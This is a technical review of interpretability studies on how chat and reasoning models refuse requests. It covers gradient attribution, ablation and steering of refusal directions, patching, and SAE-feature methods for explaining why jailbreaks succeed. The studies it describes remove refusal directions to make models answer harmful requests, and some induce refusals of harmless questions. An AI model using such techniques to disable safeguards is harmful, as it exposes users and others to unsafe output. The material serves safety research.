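Suppose two functions of one variable are both 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the current value, x = 1. The first rises steadily, while the second peaks at 2 when x = 0.5 and is still falling at x = 1. By completeness, integrated gradients gives both a score of 1, even though a small increase in x would raise the first function and lower the second.

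The theorem has three main conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify.
- The baseline puts some weight outside the range of values that the question is about.
- The possible models include ones that combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

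Suppose someone uses the score to decide between two local behaviours, A and B. Let specificity be the probability of correctly concluding A, and sensitivity the probability of correctly concluding B, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignored the score and flipped a coin would achieve equality.

For refusal, the theorem covers questions such as whether slightly weakening a component would make the model less likely to refuse. The plain gradient gives the correct answer if the change is small enough. Integrated gradients can fail because it includes the model's behaviour far from the current activation, which is also how it gets around saturation. Completeness gives the exact effect of replacing a single component with its baseline value, but the theorem doesn't cover that question because it involves the baseline.

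The theorem concerns the worst case, so it may not describe the particular kinds of networks that training produces. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, any complete and linear method gets the direction of the local effect wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in nearly all of these tests. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of the networks was a language model, and the tests measured local effects, so these results don't contradict the correlations of 0.58 and 0.68 that Im and colleagues found for complete removal.

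The theorem's counterexamples need only a few linear pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) understates this result by calling it unsurprising, reasoning that a linear explanation obviously can't capture a highly non-linear model. The paper's own theorems show that scores for individual features also fail on very simple functions when features are correlated, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead. Scoring the two harm detectors as a pair would correctly show that the model stops refusing when both are removed.

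Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka attribution, because it learns an ordering of components and its scores don't have to add up to a particular total. They add that it directly optimises for a chosen task, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. But that task is to preserve an answer while replacing other components, so a component's high rank still doesn't show how the model would respond to a small change in that component.

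Bilodeau and colleagues can guarantee a remedy that runs the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. In their example, detecting with a sensitivity above 90% whether any of ten features affects the output takes about 20,000 runs, assuming a limit on how steep the model can be. Patching one component of a language model at a few intermediate strengths would take far fewer runs and would show directly where the refusal measure is flat and where it changes, although it could miss a narrow transition between two of the strengths.

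## What do patching and ablation show about refusal?

Removing one direction from a chat model's activations can stop it refusing harmful requests, and adding the same direction can make it refuse harmless ones. Several groups have replicated this result, which comes from experiments on the model rather than from gradient estimates. It shows that researchers can control refusal through the direction. Showing that an unmodified model uses the direction to decide whether to refuse is harder, because an intervention can miss real causes and can produce effects that never occur in ordinary use.

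### One direction in 13 models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They chose a direction for each model from many candidates, then ran two tests on new prompts. When they removed the direction, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful instructions, and many of their answers were unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed most models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but accuracy consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

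These two tests are the basis for their claim that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. But another experiment in the same paper limits the claim of necessity. These are the shares of 159 harmful requests that models answered after losing the direction:

| Model | With its default system prompt | Without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
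| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines. With that prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to almost none of the requests, even with the direction removed. Either something else kept it from answering, or the direction was a poor fit for that setting. Either way, a direction that is necessary for refusals under one system prompt may not be necessary under another.

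Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to find such a direction. They also say it is unclear what the direction represents. It could be harm or danger rather than refusal.

### Harm, refusal and different reasons to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make models interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. The researchers add that a model may judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it, which could explain some refusals of harmless questions.

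The steering evidence varies between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements. In Llama-3.1-8B, it first appeared to reverse 23%, but a second test that matched the size of the steering vectors and included random directions for comparison found no reversals.

Models also refuse for different reasons. Joad and colleagues computed 11 directions from different kinds of request. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly unrelated. Adding any of the directions raised refusal rates similarly, but the wording of the refusals differed. For example, a direction from requests that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that the model isn't human.

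Removing the directions gave less uniform results. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts that each model no longer refused:

| Source of the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 types | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

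Joad and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared core plus parts specific to each type. The table shows that the prompts used to compute the direction matter a great deal. It doesn't show that controlling refusal takes several directions, because the mixture is still a single direction.

The low figures for core safety are also hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which reports that removing a safety direction made refusals of safety-related prompts collapse, while 30 to 50% of other refusals remained. The table's prompts cover several types of refusal, but this mix would explain the 1.8% in Gemma only if very few of the prompts were about safety.

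A more direct way to ask how many directions refusal needs is to remove several at once. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, did this with up to five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They counted a removal as successful only if the reply still made sense:

steerability = average of (1 − refused) × coherent

Both terms are 0 or 1 for each reply. For harmful requests, one direction was enough in both models, and more added little. Different extraction methods found distinct directions that worked about equally well, so the refusal direction isn't unique.

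Wang and colleagues then instructed the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Removing the safety directions did little to stop these refusals. Removing five directions computed from non-safety refusals also failed, as Llama kept refusing and Qwen's replies became incoherent. A model can therefore refuse without the direction that controls safety refusals.

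### What to put in place of the direction

Setting the activation's component along a direction to zero assumes that zero means "no refusal signal". If the component averages 8 for harmful requests and 5 for harmless ones, setting it to zero moves a harmful request past the harmless average to a value that neither kind of request normally produces.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) make this argument in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the component's usual value when the model isn't refusing. They tested ten models using the component's average on harmless prompts as the reference point instead of zero. The choice mattered most in an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. It produced strings of digits and word fragments when the reference point was zero, but wrote coherent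 text and no longer refused when they used the harmless average.

Removing a refusal direction can decrease or increase refusals, depending on how researchers remove it. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson removed a refusal direction by editing the model's weights, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero. Removing the direction from one layer's activations instead made the model switch from refusing to answering on 17 of 100 requests and from answering to refusing on 33, so refusals increased overall. The replies were coherent, and removing random directions of the same size changed no decisions.

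This may be because zero was on the refusing side for many of these requests, although the study doesn't test that explanation. A report that researchers "removed the refusal direction" therefore leaves out information that can determine the result. The result also depends on the model. The same weight edit reduced refusals from 100% to 0% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

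### Models that reason before they refuse

An ordinary chat model has to choose between refusing and answering by the time it starts its reply. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which becomes part of the context for its reply. Its first output token begins the reasoning, so a logit difference measured there may be a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then five replies from each chain. In all four models they tested, replies that shared a chain were more similar in compliance than replies that shared only a prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the chain almost completely determined whether the model complied.

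In one smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of reasoning was sometimes enough to determine whether the model complied. For one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 replies each. Removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30% of their original value.

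Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to separate the two influences in the same DeepSeek model. They used 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused, and steered its activations away from refusal:

| Steering during the reply | Chain of thought | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
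| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

Steering alone changed 39 decisions and the new reasoning alone changed 48, so at most 87 decisions changed under one or the other. Applying both changed 94. At least seven refusals therefore changed only when both were applied, as in the OR gate with two harm detectors. An experiment that varied only the activations or only the reasoning would have missed a cause of these refusals.

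Yang and colleagues also conclude that the original reasoning actively reinforced refusal, because compliance rose from 39% to 70% without it. However, their comparison doesn't include a run with both reasoning and steering removed, so some of the increase may have come from requests that the model would have answered without reasoning even if it hadn't been steered.

The evidence on GPT-OSS-20B conflicts. Reblitz-Richardson tested three directions on held-out requests. One turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, another turned none, and the third removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. The paper concludes that no single direction removes refusal in this model.

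Three failures can't rule out every direction, and Yamaguchi and colleagues did increase compliance in the same model. They scored each answer partly on how specific and convincing it was, so incoherent text is unlikely to explain their result. The two studies used different prompts and scoring methods, which may account for some of the disagreement. Both found that a single direction gives weaker control over GPT-OSS than over typical chat models.

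Reblitz-Richardson had more success with the written reasoning. When the model's reasoning began with an argument that the request was harmful, the model refused all seven harmless requests. When it began with an argument that the request was not harmful, the model answered six out of ten requests that it normally refused, and five out of ten in a repeat. These samples are small, but they suggest that in this model the decision is not yet fixed when the reasoning begins.

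### What patching adds

Ablating a refusal direction tests whether refusal depends on it, but not what information in the request leads to the refusal. Patching between matched requests can address this. Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs in OLMo-3-7B to ask whether refusal depends on the model's broad representation of morality or on something narrower. The experiment first patched the whole activation and then only the part that lay along k directions associated with moral content:

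R(k) = effect of patching k moral directions / effect of patching everything

| k | R for refusal | R for moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Adding moral directions beyond the third increased the effect on moral judgement but not on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced about as much of the refusal effect (0.33) as the whole moral set. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model responds to perceived harm rather than to broader moral content.

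The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The confidence interval for the overall difference between refusal and judgement included zero, and the experiment measured movement along a refusal direction rather than whether the model refused. The pattern was also different in Llama-3.1-8B (0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement), so the conclusion doesn't hold for every model.

The direction of patching also matters. In Llama, copying activations from a more harmful request into a less harmful one (denoising) raised the refusal signal by 0.142, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.086 to 0.212. The reverse patch (noising) changed it by −0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who ran only the noising test might conclude that Llama's refusals don't depend on this information.

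Reblitz-Richardson found that noising did work in earlier layers of Llama, which suggests that this pattern comes from timing, although an OR gate would also produce it. The model may have already computed the decision to refuse by the layer originally tested, so removing the harmful content there was too late to change it. Patching the same information at several layers can help distinguish a duplicate cause from a decision made earlier.

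### Causes that an ablation hides

Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which self-repair by later components made up for about 70% of the effect of removing a component. In the three-signal example, removing the largest signal lowers z from 5 to −1, and the model complies. If self-repair reverses 70% of that drop, z falls by 1.8, to 3.2, and the model still refuses.

Refusal features may also show self-repair. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier refusal features.

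Redundancy, as in the OR gate, has a similar effect to self-repair but doesn't require the other components to change their outputs. Researchers can tell the two apart by recording those outputs before and after the removal to see whether they change to compensate, as they do under self-repair.

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) looked for redundancy by removing the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP layers. In four models, removing it from the outputs of 28 to 48% of these components before a chosen layer was 88 to 101% as effective at stopping refusals as intervening on the residual stream.

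Components outside the selected set can still contribute to refusal. When Siu and colleagues intervened only on those components, harmful answers stayed rare in Gemma 2 2B (1.6%) and Phi-4-mini (3.3%), but reached 17.8% in Mistral Small 3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B.

Siu and colleagues call their selected sets of components sufficient, meaning that changing these components is enough to stop refusals. This differs from the sufficiency expected of a circuit, whose components should be able to produce refusals by themselves.

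### Effects that an intervention creates

Patching can also change an output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) summarises a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues that combines a disconnected signal with a dormant one.

An example for refusal needs two numbers, x and y. Suppose x is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, but no later layer uses it. Suppose also that y is always 0, although later layers would add 10y to the refusal measure if y changed. The model decides whether to refuse using some other part of the network.

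Patching x alone does nothing because nothing uses it, and patching y alone does nothing because it is the same in both runs. But now patch the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. This component is 1/√2 in the harmful run and −1/√2 in the harmless one, so copying the harmful value into the harmless run adds √2 along the diagonal:

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

Now y is 1 and the refusal measure rises by 10. Ablation has the same problem, since removing the diagonal component from the harmful run changes (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and lowers the measure by 5. Both interventions change the refusal measure, so the diagonal direction does control refusal in a sense, but the unmodified model never uses this route.

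Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitively correct explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They disputed whether the proposed test can tell interventions that work through a dormant route from genuine explanations, since a real representation may also include parts that later layers ignore. They didn't dispute that an intervention can work through a dormant route, but they attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

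The refusal direction is probably less vulnerable than a direction found by optimising for a change in output. In the example, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages is (2, 0), which has no dormant part, so patching along it does nothing. Choosing the most effective of many candidate directions brings back some of the risk, because a candidate that happens to include a dormant part may perform better.

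An intervention can also damage the model so badly that it can no longer refuse. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes removing from a Mistral model a direction translated from a different kind of network. The attack success rate was 92.5%, but only 3.0% of the successful replies were coherent.

### Controls

Researchers use random directions to test whether any disturbance of similar size would have the same effect. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, removing a refusal direction from a state-space model (a type of network without attention) gave an attack success rate of 41.5%, compared with 9.0% for random directions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no clear trend as the random directions were made stronger, but this control used only one run.

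Smaller models may be more fragile under ablation. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) tested the removal of random directions from three Qwen3 models. Refusal rates stayed the same in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate rose from 22% to 45%, so part of the effect of removing a refusal direction from that model may be unrelated to refusal.

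Random controls are easy to pass if they disturb the model less than the main experiment does, so a fair control has to match the size of the change. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and its component along a random direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of its length. Epifantsev and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.34 between this model's activations on harmful prompts and the refusal direction. Removing the refusal direction would therefore take away a component about 22 times as large as removing a typical random direction would.

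Reblitz-Richardson tested whether removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B had side effects. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy on 48 moral judgements from 75% to 60.4%, while random changes of the same size left accuracy at about 74.7%. Removing it at half strength lowered accuracy by 8.3 percentage points without changing the refusal rate. In this model, the direction evidently carries information that matters for more than refusal.

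A stricter control is to remove a direction that looked plausible but failed validation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this control to study capitulation rather than refusal. It also runs the modified and unmodified models through the same software, so that differences in implementation can't be mistaken for an effect.

Experiments on SAE features need a control of their own. An SAE reconstructs an activation imperfectly, so replacing the original with the reconstruction changes the model even if no feature has changed. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the reconstruction error:

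h' = h + D(z' − z)

Here h is the original activation, z and z' are the feature values before and after the edit, and the matrix D converts features back into activations. If z' = z, the activation stays exactly the same. The formula isolates the effect of the edit, but the model might never produce the edited activation on its own.

Studies need a scoring method that recognises refusals as well as a coherence check that catches broken output. Yang and colleagues labelled replies from their reasoning model by hand and found that phrase matching identified only 36% of the refusals, while a classifier identified 84%. A study that relies on phrase matching could count a coherent but unusually worded refusal as a success.

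Testing on held-out prompts guards against choosing an intervention that works only on the examples used to find it. Siu and colleagues report results on a held-out test set, but according to their methods section, they chose the layer for each model by its performance on the full test set, so the set wasn't completely unseen. The bias is probably small because they chose among a limited number of layers. Even success on new prompts may not show that an intervention works for other types of refusal if the prompts are all of the same type, since most of the directions in Joad and colleagues' table transferred poorly between types.

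### Control over a decision, and how the model makes it

An ablation that passes these controls shows that changing the direction in a particular way changes refusals on a particular kind of prompt. A developer can use this result to show, for example, that a safeguard is fragile, without knowing how the model normally decides whether to refuse. The model may not use that direction to decide when no one intervenes.

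*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines factual questions that a model might decline to answer. Steering along a refusal direction changed the opening of the reply, and the rest followed from that opening. Forcing the opening words, without directly changing any activations, produced the same outcome. The direction therefore controlled how the reply began, but the experiment didn't identify the earlier computation that normally determines whether the model refuses or answers.

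Many components may contribute to a refusal even when a single direction controls it. In OLMo-3-7B, removing one direction could eliminate refusals. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head in that model contributed specifically to the refusal decision. The top head accounted for 11.7% of the total, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLP layers supplied about 38% of the overall signal. One direction was enough to control the decision because the contributions of all these components combined along it.

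To show that the unmodified model uses the direction, researchers need evidence from activation values that occur naturally. The activation's component along the direction should differ between closely matched requests, one refused and one answered, and copying its value from one run to the other should change the decision. The effect should also pass through later parts of the model that are active in ordinary refusals, which would make it less likely that the patch works through a pathway that is normally inactive.

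## Can gradients find the features behind one refusal or one jailbreak?

The refusal direction summarises many requests, so it doesn't explain why a model refused one request or why one jailbreak worked. Explaining either requires identifying the features involved, but a single SAE can have over 100,000 features, each of which can act at every token of the prompt. Patching them all isn't practical, so researchers have used gradients to choose which ones to patch. How well this works depends on how close the request is to the border between refusal and compliance, and on whether the researchers update the gradient-based scores as they go.

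### What would tip a request into refusal?

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for early features that strengthen the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B. Their refusal measure, R, is the projection of the last token's activation at layer 15 onto that direction. They computed the gradient of R with respect to the activations at layer 5 and compared it with the direction dᵢ of each SAE feature:

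score of feature i = sum over prompt tokens of dᵢ · ∇R

A high score means that adding a little of the feature at layer 5 should strengthen the refusal signal ten layers later.

They wrote three prompts that they expected to be close to the border. The model answered all three. For each prompt, they then steered with three of the five highest-scoring features:

| Prompt | Features they steered with |
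|---|---|
| Develop a strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination |
| Run a lab experiment on a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse |
| Get a client to transfer payment for a service | Scam, hiding, fake |

Steering added the feature at every prompt token, usually at its highest recorded activation. The model then generally refused, for reasons that fit the feature. With the "scam" feature, for example, it declined to explain how to scam people. The "apocalypse" feature required 1.5 times its maximum activation, and even then the reply reads more like a warning than a refusal. For the hugging prompt, randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on R. The features with the most negative scores for that prompt concerned friendly gestures, farewells and greetings.

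One reader objected that models often invent justifications for refusing, so the stated reasons are weak evidence of the cause. An author agreed in general but pointed out that these reasons matched the features. Steering with the refusal direction produced different reasons, which suggests that the features changed how the model interpreted the request.

The gradient scores leave out the activations, so they don't show which features were active in the original prompt. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) distinguishes a gradient, which finds features that could cause a reply, from an attribution, which also requires the feature to be active. A "sexual content" feature may be barely active on a request about hugging and still get a high gradient score. So Lee and colleagues' method finds what would make the model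 refuse a request, which may differ from what makes it refuse similar requests in practice.

Steering doesn't close this gap. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied a feature that is active when a model doesn't recognise a name. Strong steering with it made the model decline to answer factual questions, but setting it to naturally occurring values had hardly any effect. A refusal direction they tested as a control did have an effect at natural values. Lee and colleagues mostly kept to activation values that their features reach somewhere in ordinary text, but they added the features at every token at once, and a real request is unlikely to activate them that way.

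### Why the method needs borderline prompts

In the discussion below the write-up, an author called the three prompts "very cherry-picked". The author said the method seemed to work for prompts that the model would refuse after a small push in one conceptual direction, and even then it was sensitive to phrasing. For prompts far from the border between compliance and refusal, the author didn't expect the features to be very interpretable. This was an impression that the author hadn't tested with measurements, but it is what we would expect from saturation.

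Suppose the refusal signal depends on the evidence of harm, s, and very slightly on an unrelated feature, u, such as punctuation:

R = σ(s) + 0.02u

where σ is the sigmoid function. The gradient then gives these slopes:

| Request | Slope for evidence of harm | Slope for punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless (s = −5) | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Borderline (s = 0) | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Clearly harmful (s = 5) | 0.007 | 0.02 |

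Evidence of harm scores about 12 times as high as punctuation for the borderline request, but punctuation scores three times as high for the other two, even though going from s = −5 to s = 5 changes R by 0.99. For those two requests, a researcher who looked at the top of the list would find features that apparently have nothing to do with refusal.

R is a projection, so it can't saturate at layer 15 itself. But the ten layers of attention and MLPs between the features and the projection can saturate, as the two harm detectors did in the earlier example. Lee and colleagues suggest that this might happen with prompts the model already refuses, which would leave little signal in the gradient, but they haven't tested it.

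The decision margin could also be part of the explanation. If a request is far from the border between refusal and compliance, one feature may be too weak to make the model refuse it, even if the gradient is the same everywhere. That would explain why steering stops working, but not why the top features stop making sense. Computing the scores for a large random set of prompts would help to separate the two explanations. An author suggested that the size of the gradient might identify borderline prompts.

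If the method works only near the border, that is a serious limitation, because the refusals that matter most for safety are firm refusals of clearly harmful requests.

### Explaining the first word instead of the refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues studied such refusals in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured refusal by comparing the probability of "I", which begins a typical refusal, with that of the token that begins the reply when they steer the model away from refusing. They took 100 harmful requests from each of three datasets. For each request, they used attribution patching to choose a small set of SAE features, changed the activations of those features, and had a classifier judge whether the reply was harmful.

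Attribution patching alone chose poor features. In Gemma, the top ones often concerned "creativity" or "programming syntax", and changing them affected refusal much less than steering did. The results improved greatly when Yeo and colleagues used attribution patching to rank only the features in each layer that were most similar to the refusal direction. Similarity alone was enough in Llama but not in Gemma.

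They blame the refusal measure, which compares only two opening words, although a refusal is more than its first token. The scores therefore reflect anything that favors one of those words over the other. A feature that makes the model more likely to open with a heading or a block of code could score highly even if it has nothing to do with harm.

The paper's appendix makes saturation a less likely explanation for the failure, because the method it calls attribution patching is actually integrated gradients with 10 steps. This method averages gradients over a path, so a flat slope at the starting point can't fully explain the failure, although 10 steps could still miss a sharp transition. Measuring the effect on the first token can't fully explain it either, since the successful version of the method uses the same measure. That version's restriction probably helps by excluding features that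 affect the first token for other reasons.

Attribution patching needs two prompts of similar length, which is hard to arrange for arbitrary harmful requests, so Yeo and colleagues instead compared each request with the same request run with the refusal direction removed, as their appendix describes. Their scores therefore reflect the effect of removing the direction, rather than the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one. The method also uses the refusal direction to choose the candidates, so it will miss any cause of refusal that doesn't involve that direction. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the approach depends on the quality of the direction and may not generalize to requests that are especially hard to jailbreak.

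The tests also show that changing the features can control refusal, but not that the model ordinarily uses them this way. To suppress refusal, the researchers pushed the chosen features to negative values, which an SAE's features never take on their own. They also chose and tested the features on the same requests in order to compare search methods, so the scores don't measure how well the features would work on new requests.

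In a further experiment, they searched for features separately in seven categories of harmful request. A few features appeared in every category (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama), and the others were specific to certain kinds of harm. Suppressing the specific features weakened the shared ones by about half in both models, while suppressing random sets 100 times as large weakened them by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This is consistent with a chain in which features for particular kinds of harm activate more general refusal features.

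Yeo and colleagues also compared disguised harmful requests with plainly worded versions that the models refused. When the disguise worked, the shared features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama than for the plain version. When it failed, they were only 18% and 10% weaker. This suggests that these jailbreaks may work by suppressing refusal features, but testing that directly requires restoring the missing activations.

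Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoid the first-token problem by scoring features by their effect on the probability of a whole reply. They studied misalignment rather than refusal, using a model that gave misaligned answers after training on inaccurate health information. They sampled the model until the same prompt had produced both a normal reply and a misaligned one, then subtracted the scores for one reply from the scores for the other. They used 35 such pairs to select 100 features. This set contained more features that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than a set of 100 chosen by how much their activations had changed.

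The same approach should work for refusals, but again only on borderline prompts, which a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that their estimate is poor on the plateau of a sigmoid.

### Restoring a refusal one patch at a time

Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that a model refuses and a jailbroken version that the model answers. It copies activation values from the refused run into the jailbroken run, one feature at one token per step, until the model begins its reply as it did when it refused. The copied values are LOCA's explanation of why the jailbreak worked.

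This is denoising, so it tests whether the patches are sufficient to restore the refusal. It is also a stronger test than steering at a strength the researcher chose, because it uses values the features had in another run. Che and Li use a similar test, which they call installation, but they also run tests in the other direction, which LOCA lacks.

Patching normally requires two prompts with the same structure, but a jailbreak can be dozens of times as long as the original request. Kumar and Ahuja deal with this as follows:

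- The system prompt comes before the request and is identical in both runs, so they ignore it.
- They stretch or shrink the original request to the length of the jailbreak, by repeating tokens or skipping some. If the request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 40, each original token provides the values for four jailbreak tokens.
- The chat template's tokens after the request are the same in both prompts, so they match one to one.

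The matching within the request does not matter much. In Llama, random matches worked about as well, as did matches based on how similar the activations were. Kumar and Ahuja find this counterintuitive and suggest that most tokens of the original request contain a similar safety signal. If so, a patch at a particular word probably restores a general sign that the request is harmful, rather than information about that word. The tokens that LOCA selects may still show where the jailbroken run is sensitive to this signal.

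To choose a patch, LOCA gives every combination of a token i and a feature direction v a first-order score:

score(i, v) = (∇ᵢL · v) × ((h_refused − h_jailbroken) · v)

Here L is the KL divergence between the first-token predictions of the two runs, ∇ᵢL is its gradient at token i, and the two h's are the matched activations. This is attribution patching along one direction. If the slope along v is −2 and the refused run's value is 1.5 higher, the score is −3, which predicts that the patch will lower the divergence by 3. LOCA applies the patch with the most negative score, completes the forward pass, computes a new gradient at the patched state, and repeats.

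Because the search starts from a complying run, it reaches the flat end of the KL divergence only as the refusal returns.

### How many patches it takes

Kumar and Ahuja took their prompts from a collection of 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made with 35 methods. They kept the pairs in which the model refused the original request and answered the jailbreak, and allowed up to 20 patches. These are the average numbers needed to restore the refusal:

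| Model | Patches | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6–8 | Early layers |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9 | From layer 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | Layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | Layer 10 |

In Llama, LOCA restored the original first token in every case by layer 7. It is unclear how many pairs these results cover, because the text lists 225 eligible pairs for Llama while the main figure's caption lists 50.

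The methods of Lee and colleagues and of Yeo and colleagues usually failed to restore the refusal, even after 20 patches. But Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt both methods to a task they weren't designed for. Lee and colleagues steered at every prompt token, whereas each patch here changes only one token. The adapted version of Yeo and colleagues' method, as the appendix describes it, omits both the restriction to features similar to the refusal direction and the averaging over 10 steps. It therefore resembles the unrestricted version that Yeo and colleagues had already found to work poorly.

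A comparison between LOCA and two simplified versions of itself is fairer. One version averages the gradient over all tokens and ranks the patches once. The other computes a separate gradient for each token but still ranks the patches only once. Full LOCA did better than both in Gemma-2-2B on every measure. It differs from the token-specific version only in recomputing its scores, so recomputation must account for that part of the improvement. (They didn't test a version that recomputes an averaged gradient.)

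### Why recomputing the scores helps

Suppose a model refuses when z is above 0, and three features contribute to z:

z = −8 + 6 · min(1, a + b) + 4c

All three features are 1 in the refused run, so z = 2. The jailbreak sets them all to 0, so z = −8. The gradient there is 6 for a and b and 4 for c. A method that ranks the features once patches a and b first. But these two form an OR gate, so the second patch adds nothing, z stays at −2, and the model still complies. A method that recomputes the gradient after each patch also starts with a, but the slope for b is then zero, so it patches c next and brings z to 2 with two patches.

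Recomputing can also reveal features that a single ranking misses, such as the dormant "hydra" features in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, which become active only once researchers suppress others. Setting a feature's activation to zero changes nothing if it is already zero, so an attribution for ablation gives that feature a score of exactly zero until something else in the network changes.

But recomputation doesn't solve every problem. Replace the OR gate with an AND gate:

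z = −8 + 6 · max(0, a + b − 1) + 4c

Now a and b both have a slope of zero at the start. LOCA patches c, which brings z to −4 but leaves both slopes at zero. Patching a and b together would restore the refusal, but the gradient gives no reason to try either. In a real model the slopes are rarely exactly zero, so LOCA might eventually restore the refusal, but with more patches than necessary.

This also means the set of patches may not be the smallest possible, although Kumar and Ahuja call their explanations minimal. LOCA picks the patch that looks best at each step and never checks whether the earlier ones are still necessary. A simple test would be to undo each patch in turn at the end.

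### How accurate the scores are

Kumar and Ahuja compared the predicted and actual effects of 28,000 patches in Llama, using 20 patches at each of seven layers for each of 200 jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.809, so the predictions account for about 65% of the variation in the actual effects. As expected, the errors were largest at layer 3, the earliest layer they tested, and much smaller by layer 7.

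The comparison covers only patches that LOCA selected, so it can reveal effects that the gradient overestimated but not effects that it missed. Many of the 20 patches also came after the refusal had returned, when there was little divergence left to remove, so their errors were probably small whether or not the gradient predicted effects well.

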